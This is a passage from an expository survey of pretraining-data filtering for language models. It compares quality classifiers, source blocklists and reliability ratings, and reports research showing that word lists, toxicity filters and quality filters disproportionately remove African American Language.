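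The rule is still strict overall. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) estimates that GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of the data. This matches the reduction from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes that Dodge and colleagues report. That reduction includes deduplication, so the classifier alone probably discarded a little less. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues used the same rule with α = 3, which kept 24% of pages. They chose that setting because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

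### When a stricter filter makes the data worse

Gao tested whether stricter filtering of this kind keeps improving a model. He filtered Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, took 40 gigabytes of text from each, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each sample. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell.

To find out why, he measured how much of the remaining text resembled books. This share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear earlier. The classifier had learned to favour pages like those Reddit users link to, and a strict enough threshold removed other kinds of good writing.

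*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) examined what such a classifier's score measures. In theory, the score depends on how common a kind of page is in the good set divided by how common it is in the crawl. Suppose encyclopedia entries make up 4% of the good set and 2% of the crawl, while worked exam answers make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the crawl. The encyclopedia entries are more typical of the good set, but their ratio is only 2, which would give them a score of 0.67. The exam answers have a ratio of 10 and would score 0.91. High scores therefore go to pages that are unusual for the web as well as similar to the good examples.

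The researchers trained small models on increasingly selective slices of a web dataset. For most of the good sets, accuracy on school science questions kept rising as the filter got stricter, but the models didn't keep getting better at predicting the good set itself. With two of the sets, strictly filtered models predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The strict filters favoured the part of the good set that looked least like the web, which happened to resemble the test questions.

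They also asked whether the scores measure quality in a general sense. If one body of text is better than another, a model trained on it might do better even at predicting the worse text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This was mostly true when the researchers lowered quality by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they sorted text by classifier score. They conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of style and subject, and that filters are more useful for removing bad text than for finding a small "golden" selection.

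### Ratings from a language model

A developer can change which documents a classifier favors by changing its examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of building training datasets, settled on a fastText classifier whose good examples were answers to instructions, many of them AI-generated, and popular explanations from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. The classifier therefore favors text that sounds like a helpful answer, and the filter keeps the 10% of documents that score highest.

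Another approach is to ask a language model to rate pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced the best-known example, FineWeb-Edu. Its developers had Llama 3 rate a sample of FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, and kept pages with a predicted rating of 3 or more. The classifier is needed because running a large model on every page would cost far too much. With this approach, developers can describe what they want in a prompt instead of looking for a website that has it, but the filter depends on how well the large model rates pages and how well the classifier predicts those ratings.

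Small classifiers copy a large model's quality labels imperfectly. For *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, a large model sorted pages into low, medium and high quality, partly by factual reliability and use of credible sources. The small classifier matched these labels with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 75%. It cannot look up facts, so at best it learns what reliable pages tend to look like.

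Results also vary by language. In a test on French, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier trained on FineWeb-Edu's examples gave no improvement over unfiltered text, while one trained on DataComp-LM's examples did. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) manually reviewed the 25 pages that each of its classifiers ranked highest and the 25 it ranked lowest. The top pages were informative and well organized, and the bottom ones were badly written or said little. It then compared how different classifiers ranked the same pages, to see how much factors such as grammar, content and stray symbols affected each one's rankings. A reader would probably agree with any of the classifiers about the best and worst pages, but the threshold for keeping a page usually falls in the middle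 of the ranking.

### Current practice at one developer

The American company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. According to Beam's report, Reflection had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text after deduplication. Heuristic rules removed 68% of this and a quality classifier removed 55% of the rest, which left 6.7 trillion. Reflection used separate filters for pages about mathematics, code and science, because the standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical text it kept.

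Reflection built its own quality classifier after testing the ones from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu. One test used a small set of pages chosen to expose mistakes, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DataComp-LM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection's 0.91. Reflection's was likely to score higher because Reflection picked the pages and trained its classifier to match its own idea of quality. But the classifier also helped in training. With DataComp-LM's, a model would have needed about 35% more compute to predict general web text equally well. Reflection also found that larger models did best with a less selective filter, which fits Nait Saada and colleagues' advice to concentrate on removing bad text.

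Reflection's report is more than 150 pages long and has one paragraph on harmful content in the pretraining data. Reflection writes that it used automated filtering to remove "not safe for work" material and to remove or redact personal data, and that future filtering will target individual harms. It gives no classifier, word list, threshold, error rate or share of text removed. It also doesn't make clear whether the filter was applied to whole sites or single pages, so an outsider can't tell whether a frank page about sexual health would have been kept.

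## When do the two methods disagree?

Source-level and document-level filters disagree about pages that look harmless but come from a blocked host, and pages that look harmful but come from an allowed one. How often each filter is right depends on what share of the host's pages are harmful and on the classifier's error rates.

### Two invented hosts

Suppose hosts A and B have 10,000 pages each, and 2% of A's pages and 60% of B's are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A developer could run the classifier on both hosts, or put B on a URL blocklist and keep every page from A.

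| Action | Harmful pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Harmful pages left on that host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on A | 180 | 196 | 20 |
| Classifier on B | 5,400 | 80 | 600 |
| Blocking B | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

On A, more than half of the pages the classifier removes are harmless. It removes 90% of harmful pages and only 2% of harmless ones, but A has 49 harmless pages for every harmful one. On B, about 98.5% of the pages the same classifier removes are harmful.

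The blocklist and the classifier disagree about 4,896 of the 20,000 pages. The classifier is correct on about 84% of these, most of which are harmless pages on B. Which method to use also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Blocking B removes 600 more harmful pages than running the classifier on it, but also 3,920 more harmless ones, or about 6.5 for each extra harmful page. Losing that many harmless pages isn't worthwhile if the harmful ones are merely rude, but it may be if they explain how to make a nerve agent.

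If keeping a harmful page is as bad as losing a harmless one, blocking a host beats this classifier only when more than about 91% of the host's pages are harmful. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even point falls to about 50%, and the developer should block B.

The developer could also block B and run the classifier on A. This leaves only 20 of the 6,200 harmful pages but removes 30% of the harmless ones. Running the classifier on both hosts leaves 620 harmful pages and removes 2% of the harmless ones.

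### Combining a source's record with a document's score

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of harmful pages for each harmless one. A page's prior odds, before anyone reads it, are those of its host. They are 200 to 9,800, or about 0.02, on A and 6,000 to 4,000, or 1.5, on B.

If a host has H harmful and S harmless pages, the classifier flags 0.90 × H of the first and 0.02 × S of the second. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a flagged page is harmful:

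(0.90 × H) / (0.02 × S) = (H / S) × 45

The 45 is the classifier's likelihood ratio, or how many times more often it flags a harmful page than a harmless one. So the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A flagged page has a 48% chance of being harmful on A (odds of about 0.92) and about a 99% chance on B (odds of 67.5). For a page the classifier doesn't flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.1, so the chance that it is harmful is 0.2% on A and 13% on B.

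Most classifiers give a score rather than just a flag, and each score has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose a middling score is five times as common among harmful pages as among harmless ones. A page with that score has a 9% chance of being harmful on host A and an 88% chance on host B. A filter with a single threshold must treat the two pages the same way. A filter that also uses the host's record can keep the first and discard the second by setting a stricter threshold for hosts with bad records.

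The calculation assumes the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on every source. If B is a forum where even the friendly posts are full of swearing, the classifier will probably flag more than 2% of B's harmless pages. The classifier may also have learned to recognize B from a slogan or a standard footer, in which case multiplying by B's record counts the same evidence twice.

The developer also has to estimate each host's record, the share of its pages that should be flagged. If the classifier's error rates are constant, the developer can calculate this from how often it flags the host's pages. It flags 54.8% of B's pages, and subtracting the 2% false positive rate and dividing by 0.88 (90% minus 2%) gives 60%. This estimate is unreliable for a host with six pages. For a blogging platform, it is an average that may fit few of the blogs. That variation between blogs is also why a single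 wrong blocklist entry can do so much damage.

### Does a quality score track reliability?

A classifier could replace a source's record if its scores separated good sources from bad ones. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues tested this with a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter. On text it hadn't seen, the reconstruction distinguished good examples from random Common Crawl pages 92% of the time.

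The researchers scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples that large, the shares of the two groups that pass would differ by only about two percentage points at any threshold. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 at most thresholds, and an article's score gives almost no reason to revise an opinion based on the outlet's record. However, the researchers didn't check individual articles, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate ones.

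The filter's scores didn't match other judgments of quality much better. Across 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels.

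### School newspapers and ZIP codes

Gururangan and colleagues also wanted to know whose writing the filter favored. Web pages rarely describe their authors' circumstances, so the team used American high school newspapers, many of which have websites built from the same template. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, then used each school's ZIP code and county to look up census figures.

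Average scores were higher where homes were expensive and more adults had degrees. They were lower in rural counties and in counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016. These correlations were modest, with sizes between 0.27 and 0.33. Because these characteristics tend to occur together, the team used a regression on 968 schools to separate most of them, though its main version left out voting. Each had a small effect. With the others held constant, a doubling of home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Larger schools and public schools also scored slightly higher. Together, all the characteristics in the regression explained 14% of the variation between schools.

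Subject and style had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. A student's short, first-person restaurant review is therefore likely to get a low score however good it is.

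The filter's only input is the text, so any link with ZIP codes must come from what students write about and how they write it. The study can't show how large the effect is across the web, because the schools weren't a representative sample and the census figures describe neighborhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles.

### Why classifiers learn style

Developers may choose a newspaper as a good example because its reporters check facts, but the classifier learns from features of the text, such as formal sentences, the third person and political subjects, which a false report can share. Most of the examples also come from a small share of the sources. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents, with British and American news outlets among the most common.

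In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how style affects classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia's style, aiming to keep the information the same, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose by more. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the documents scored 2 or less originally but passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

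Some of the increase may be deserved, because a clearer page can be more educational. But the ratings behind such classifiers seem too high. When people rated 100 documents using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages could be smaller.

FineWeb-Edu's filter still prefers a certain style, even though its developers didn't use Wikipedia as the definition of good text. Avoiding trusted sources as examples can also change which style a filter prefers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same question-and-answer examples as *DataComp-LM*. Many of the texts it scored at 0% were well written and informative, and it may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. GPT-3's filter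 tended to favor political news, so an accurate news report could pass one filter and fail the other, even though the outlet's reputation was the same. *AboutMe* (2024) found that quality filters' preferences for certain topics also affect which occupations' websites they remove.

### How people rate domains

Reliability ratings start with people judging a publication's record. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often discussed. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, counted the domains on the English list as of March 2023:

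| Status | Domains |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 184 |
| No consensus | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | 178 |
| Deprecated | 125 |
| Blacklisted | 569 |

The list covers sources that editors argue about, so an excellent site that nobody disputes may be missing. Twelve other language editions have their own lists, but the English one is by far the longest.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tried to extend such ratings using the edit history of Wikipedia articles, without reading the sources. Their model uses signs such as how long citations of a domain survive and whether the editors who remove them are registered. For English articles on climate change, it identified 83% of the domains rated unreliable, and 83% of the domains it flagged had that rating. It did less well in languages with fewer active editors.

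*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merges two existing lists into a larger dataset of 2,672 domains. One list has 825 domains that a media literacy project labeled as fake, biased, satirical and so on. The other, the Iffy index, has 2,040 domains with poor factuality ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A domain with different categories in the two lists gets the worse one.

Each domain then gets a score from 0 to 1. A fake news site starts at 0, an unreliable one at 0.2 and a mixed one at 0.5. This category value makes up at least half of the score, and the rest comes from the Iffy index's own score, the number of fact-checks, the site's popularity and its age. If one of these is missing, its weight is added to the category's. Only 67 domains have a fact-check count and 704 a popularity rank, so for most domains the score nearly repeats the original lists' ratings.

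Only eight of the 2,672 domains in CRED-1 are categorized as "reliable". Loth and colleagues warn that a domain missing from the dataset is unknown, not trustworthy. A developer could therefore use CRED-1 as a blocklist but couldn't get prior odds from it for most of the web. A security blocklist wouldn't be a substitute for CRED-1, because Google's tool for detecting malware and phishing flagged only two of CRED-1's domains.

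Raters can also disagree. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that the Iffy index matched Wikipedia's list only loosely. The Iffy index and much of CRED-1 are based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which Gururangan and colleagues' news test also used for factuality, so the three don't independently confirm one another.

### Predicting a domain's rating from its articles

New sites have no reputation, so it would be useful to infer one from what they publish. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tried this with 25,141 articles from 300 domains. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated a third of the domains low in credibility, a third medium and a third high. They withheld the domain names from the system.

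A language model compared each article with Google search results to classify it as factual, mixed or misleading, and also checked it for political bias, propaganda and a deceptive title. The software then calculated the share of each domain's articles in each class, giving more weight to recent ones. Articles from the same year as the domain's latest article counted fully, those from the year before counted half, and those from two years before counted a third. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests, turned these shares into a rating.

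The system predicted the right rating for 88.4% of domains, or 83.4% without the extra weight for recent articles. GPT-5.5 got 58.9% right when asked to rate the same domains from up to five articles each. On 60 domains with articles published after the judging model's release, the system got 92% right, though with so few domains its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. The share of factual articles mattered most, followed by the amount of propaganda. The design of the web pages made no difference.

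Eldifrawi and colleagues analyzed the mistakes in one round of testing and found none among domains with eight or more articles. Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low in credibility, had only one article in the dataset. That article was neutral and factual, so the system rated the whole domain as highly credible.

Reading a source's articles can therefore recover much of its reputation, but this system does more than score their style. It checks claims against outside evidence and combines several articles before judging the source. The evidence comes from a search engine, whose results probably depend partly on the reputation of other sites. Searching for evidence on every page would be far too slow for a dataset of billions of documents. A developer could instead check a sample from each large domain and use the result as the prior odds for all its pages. The study did not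 test this, and its domains were mostly news sites that somebody had already rated.

### What happens when models train on the filtered text?

No published experiment appears to have compared otherwise identical models, one trained on text filtered by reliability ratings and the other on text filtered by a classifier. In the closest test, *DataComp-LM* ranked hosts by PageRank, a measure of how many links a site gets from other well-linked sites. It trained models with about a billion parameters and scored them on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

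| Filter | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% by PageRank | Source | 26.1 |
| Neither filter | | 27.5 |
| fastText quality classifier | Document | 30.2 |

The researchers also trained a separate model on each fifth of the ranking. All five did worse than a model trained on a random sample of the whole, and the best-linked fifth did worst. The researchers couldn't repeat the runs enough times to measure chance variation, so a difference of one point may be due to chance. The classifier's lead of about four points is more convincing. PageRank measures popularity, and popular sites can be unreliable. For example, 56 of the problem domains in CRED-1 are among the 10,000 most popular sites on the web.

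To test whether adding trusted collections would help, the same researchers replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This raised the score by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for web text that their own classifier had filtered. Trusted sources seem to help most when the rest of the data is poorly filtered.

In another approach, developers first rank the sources and then train a classifier on the ranking. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) used 90 public language models to rank tens of thousands of web domains. A domain ranked high if the models that were best at predicting its text also tended to do best on a chosen benchmark. A developer can then take all the text from the highest-ranked domains until there is enough for training. The researchers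 also trained a fastText classifier to recognize pages like those from the chosen domains and used it to select individual pages from any site. This produced slightly better models than taking whole domains. Because the domains were ranked by their usefulness for a benchmark, the result doesn't show whether the same method would work with ratings for reliability or harm.

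## Which varieties of English are lost?

Document-level filters discard African American Language (AAL) far more often than the English of newspapers and encyclopedias. AAL is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. C4's list of banned words removed roughly 40% of the pages that software labeled as AAL, compared with 8% of all pages. However, the software often mislabels pages, and AAL makes up a tiny share of web text even with little filtering.

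### How researchers find dialect in web text

Web pages are rarely labeled by dialect, and there are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a classifier. Most of the figures below rely on the one that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They collected tweets sent from the United States in 2013 with a location attached, and looked up the racial makeup of the surrounding census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. After they removed retweets, accounts with many followers and other non-conversational material, 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users remained.

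The model learns four vocabularies, one each for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, and treats every tweet as a mixture of them. Each tweet's mixture starts out close to the makeup of its author's neighborhood. Training then adjusts the mixtures to fit the words in the tweets and the vocabularies to fit the new mixtures, and repeats both steps 300 times. A tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood can therefore end up white-aligned if its words are more common in white neighborhoods. For any text, the model estimates the share of words that come from each vocabulary, and later studies treat that share as the probability that the text is in the corresponding dialect.

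*Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains that a tweet can get a high African American share because of its author's neighborhood or its words. Web pages don't include the author's neighborhood, so their share depends only on their words.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against features of AAL that linguists had described. One is habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", which refers to something that happens regularly. It was about 12 times as common in tweets by users the model classified as African American-aligned as in tweets by those it classified as white-aligned. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 leaned toward the African American vocabulary. The researchers were less sure about the Hispanic and Asian vocabularies and left both out of their analysis. The Asian one contained many foreign words. All four categories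 are American, so the model has to assign a page in Indian or Nigerian English to one of them.

Another approach is to detect grammatical features directly. Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022), in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*, trained detectors on sets of similar sentences, some with a given feature and some without. Such a detector should recognize the habitual "be" in the paper's example "I just be liking the beat" without flagging other uses of "be". The method also works for Indian English, for which *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) developed detectors for 22 features. These detectors could therefore measure how filters affect English outside the United States, which the tweet-based model can't do.

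The slowest method is to ask people who speak the dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) combined all three methods. It labeled pages with the tweet-based model, counted features with Masis and colleagues' detectors, and had three native AAL speakers with a background in linguistics judge 1,054 texts.

### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues assigned every page to its most likely dialect category and calculated how much of each category C4's word list removed:

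| Label | Removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| AAL | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

One probable cause is that the list includes a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, so a friendly conversation can trigger the filter. The Hispanic figure is less reliable than the AAL one, given Blodgett and colleagues' doubts about that category.

Deas and colleagues later counted AAL-labeled pages in C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter reduced the number of these pages by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, but reduced the whole dataset by only 8%, from about 395 million pages to 365 million.

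The word list removes long pages more often than short ones, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. In RedPajama-v2, another web dataset, pages with a high AAL score were about a third shorter on average than pages with a high white-aligned score.

The list also changed which kinds of AAL remained. Deas and colleagues found that all 17 grammatical features they looked for became less frequent after filtering. The zero copula, as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but fell far down the ranking afterward. Because AAL varies by region and class, the researchers suggest that the filter may affect some groups of speakers more than others.

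Dodge and colleagues also used an association score to measure how much more often terms for particular identities appeared in removed pages than chance would predict. Terms for sexual orientation, including "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", scored higher than terms for race or ethnicity. The researchers then read a sample of 50 pages. The list was meant to catch offensive or sexual text, but 36% of the sampled pages that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither. Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

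### AAL in twelve datasets

Deas and colleagues ran the tweet-based model on 12 public datasets. They scanned eight in full and took samples of the four largest.

| Dataset | Share of documents labeled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
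| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Two of the sampled figures differ from those calculated from the paper's counts, which are 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for Olmo-mix. RedPajama-v2 ranks first either way. It is also the least filtered, while FineWeb-Edu, which ranks last, is among the most strictly filtered. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it is meant to contain only educational text.

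The table suggests that quality classifiers reduce AAL much more than C4's word list does. The word list lowered AAL's share of C4 by about a third. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, and its AAL share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. DCLM-Baseline was made by deduplicating data prepared like RefinedWeb and applying a quality classifier, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Its AAL share is about a tenth of RefinedWeb's. These comparisons are rough because the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, FineWeb's share is only a quarter of RefinedWeb's, although both rely mainly on heuristic rules. The classifiers may also have removed many pages that weren't really AAL.

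### How many of the labeled pages are really AAL?

The native speakers read AAL-labeled pages from C4 and noted whether each contained any identifiable AAL features.

| AAL probability from the classifier | Pages in C4 | Pages with AAL features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
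| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more than half the time in every row, and its error rate was highest where it was most confident. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A model that only counts words can easily mistake a page that names rappers for a page written in AAL, and a page with nothing else on it gets the highest score. Annotators also found other varieties of English, including a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole.

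The five rows add up to about 60,000 pages, but C4 has 280,604 pages labeled AAL. For the other four-fifths, the classifier gave AAL a probability below 0.5 and chose it because every other category scored lower. The annotators didn't judge any of those pages, so nobody knows how many are in AAL.

These errors make the dataset shares unreliable, but they don't undermine the finding that the word list removes AAL disproportionately, because annotators found AAL in a larger share of the pages the list removed than of the pages it kept. The list therefore probably removed more than 37% of the real AAL.

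### Lyrics and imitation

Many of the pages with AAL features are unlike everyday speech. Deas and colleagues searched AAL-labeled pages for passages that also appear in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Nearly 15% of the AAL-labeled pages in C4 without the word list, and 12% of those in C4 itself, shared at least eight consecutive tokens with a song. The true share could be higher, because the search missed lyrics with different spelling and songs outside the collection. It could also be lower, because eight tokens are only about six words and some matches may be ordinary phrases. Lyrics are an important part of Black culture, but they differ from the language people use with friends or a chatbot.

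Some pages imitate African American Language (AAL). The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. In an earlier study that used texts known to be by AAL speakers, annotators judged only 21% to be unnatural or not written by a person. Most of the suspect C4 texts looked machine-written. Others were forum posts that exaggerated AAL features, or marketing, such as a company telling readers on social media to "ball out" by clicking a link.

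The three annotators considered 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher without the word list, so the list removed some of what its users wanted to remove. But the annotators hardly agreed on these two questions, and on stereotypes their agreement was no better than chance, so the percentages reflect their individual opinions more than a property of the dataset.

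A model trained on C4 is therefore trained on little AAL, and much of that is performance or parody. Keeping more of the labeled pages would add real AAL, but also more lyrics and lists of rappers.

### Sixteen automated filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated document-level filters, including a language detector, a toxicity classifier and the quality classifiers behind *DataComp-LM* and FineWeb-Edu. They took equal numbers of AAL and white-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2, choosing only pages to which the tweet-based model gave a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL pages lower average scores and so were more likely to discard them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL.

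Like GPT-3's filter, which favored school newspapers from wealthier ZIP codes, these filters receive only the text, so the gap has to come from wording or subject. But in C4, annotators found AAL in less than a third of the pages assigned an AAL probability of 0.8 or more. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" pages in this test were something else, and a quality filter is right to reject some of those, such as lists of search terms. The researchers also compared average scores rather than the share of pages below each filter's threshold, so the result doesn't show how many pages each filter would remove.

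In a second test, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on text that was more certain to be AAL: transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers, hip hop lyrics, and tweets that the model had labeled as AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the conversations over the other two. The test had no matching conversations between white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat AAL speech worse than other speech.

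Transcripts like these are scarce on the web, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects AAL's share more than filtering does. Their figures give this some support, since even in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, fewer than one document in 200 is labeled AAL. Removing every filter would therefore not make AAL common. A developer who wanted more of it would have to add a collection of AAL text, which is a decision about sources. The researchers warn that doing this without AAL speakers' consent and involvement could endanger their privacy or add more caricature. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in white mainstream English, which a model can do while still learning to understand AAL.

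### Toxicity classifiers and language detectors

Two other kinds of document-level filter have known problems with AAL. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran the public classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 AAL tweets and 10,000 white-aligned ones. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 for the AAL tweets and 0.15 for the others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) scored a similar selection with Perspective API. The averages were 0.36 and 0.26, and 27.9% of the AAL tweets scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap is error, because the two groups of tweets differed in content, and the AAL tweets may have contained more insults or swearing.

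Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) write in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that such errors arise partly because the people who label training comments are often unfamiliar with AAL and mistake harmless remarks for toxic ones.

Language detectors usually run before quality filters, and they sometimes fail to recognize AAL as English. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular detector, langid.py, on tweets from 2014. It missed about 20% of the English tweets that their model was most confident were AAL, but only 3% of the equivalent white-aligned tweets. When they added their dialect model as a second check, the combined system missed only 0.5% of the AAL tweets. The loss on web text is probably smaller, because pages are longer than tweets and easier to identify. However, C4's language check was strict, and the 42% that Dodge and colleagues measured for the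 word list doesn't include any AAL pages that had already failed that check.

### Do models trained on filtered text handle AAL worse?

Early experiments suggest that making a model less toxic can make it worse at predicting African American Language (AAL). Xu and colleagues didn't filter pretraining data, but they tried four ways of making an existing model, GPT-2, less toxic. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Each AAL tweet in the test was paired with a white-aligned version that had about the same content. Three of the methods change the model's predictions, and all three raised perplexity more on harmless AAL tweets than on the white-aligned versions. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAL tweets as on the white-aligned ones,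 and at the strongest setting of one method it was almost 400 times as high.

The researchers also asked people to compare the models' continuations of 50 AAL and 50 white-aligned prompts with those of the original GPT-2. The less toxic models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in AAL. But further training on non-toxic comments, the method most like data filtering, was the only one that didn't make the writing less fluent overall.

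Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions of it that excluded documents with high Perspective scores. The loosest threshold, 0.2, kept 85% of the documents, and the strictest, 0.05, kept 22%. They trained every model for the same number of steps, and C4's word list had already been applied to all four datasets.

The model trained on ordinary C4 was already worse at predicting AAL tweets than white-aligned tweets. Its loss (log perplexity) was 5.53 on AAL and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, or perplexities of about 252 and 118. Filtering documents by toxicity raised the loss on both, but more on AAL, which widened the gap between the dialects.

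The size of this effect in current models is hard to predict. Content moderators typically use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, so even 0.2 is very strict, and the average tweet in either dialect scored above it. Filtering hurt predictions most on text that Perspective rates as toxic, and more of the AAL tweets fell into that group, so some of their extra loss may come from swearing rather than dialect.

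Loss on tweets also doesn't show how well a model answers someone who writes in AAL. When Welbl and colleagues gave the models tweets to continue, Perspective scored the continuations of AAL tweets as more toxic, both before and after filtering. Human raters found about the same low level of toxicity for both dialects, and less after filtering, so the strictest filter had a benefit as well as a drawback for AAL speakers.

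*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) offers indirect evidence from six otherwise identical models trained on different datasets and tested on hundreds of kinds of text. The C4 model's perplexity reached 391,171 on arXiv papers that still contained their formatting code, but it can be 14 on academic papers in a different format. C4 discards pages with curly brackets, which are common in that code, so the model's training data probably covered the subjects but not the notation. Something similar could happen with dialect if a model is trained on plenty of text about Black Americans but little in AAL. The effect should be weaker, because C4's filters removed only part of the AAL, and AAL shares most of its words with other varieties of English.

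Developers could test for this with little extra work by measuring perplexity on AAL text whenever they compare filters. *Dolma* (2024) did this, including AAL tweets in the texts it used to compare versions of its web pipeline. Keeping more text may also hurt performance less than developers assume. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually outperformed models trained on every filtered version, including one filtered only for English.

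## Which people and places disappear from the text?

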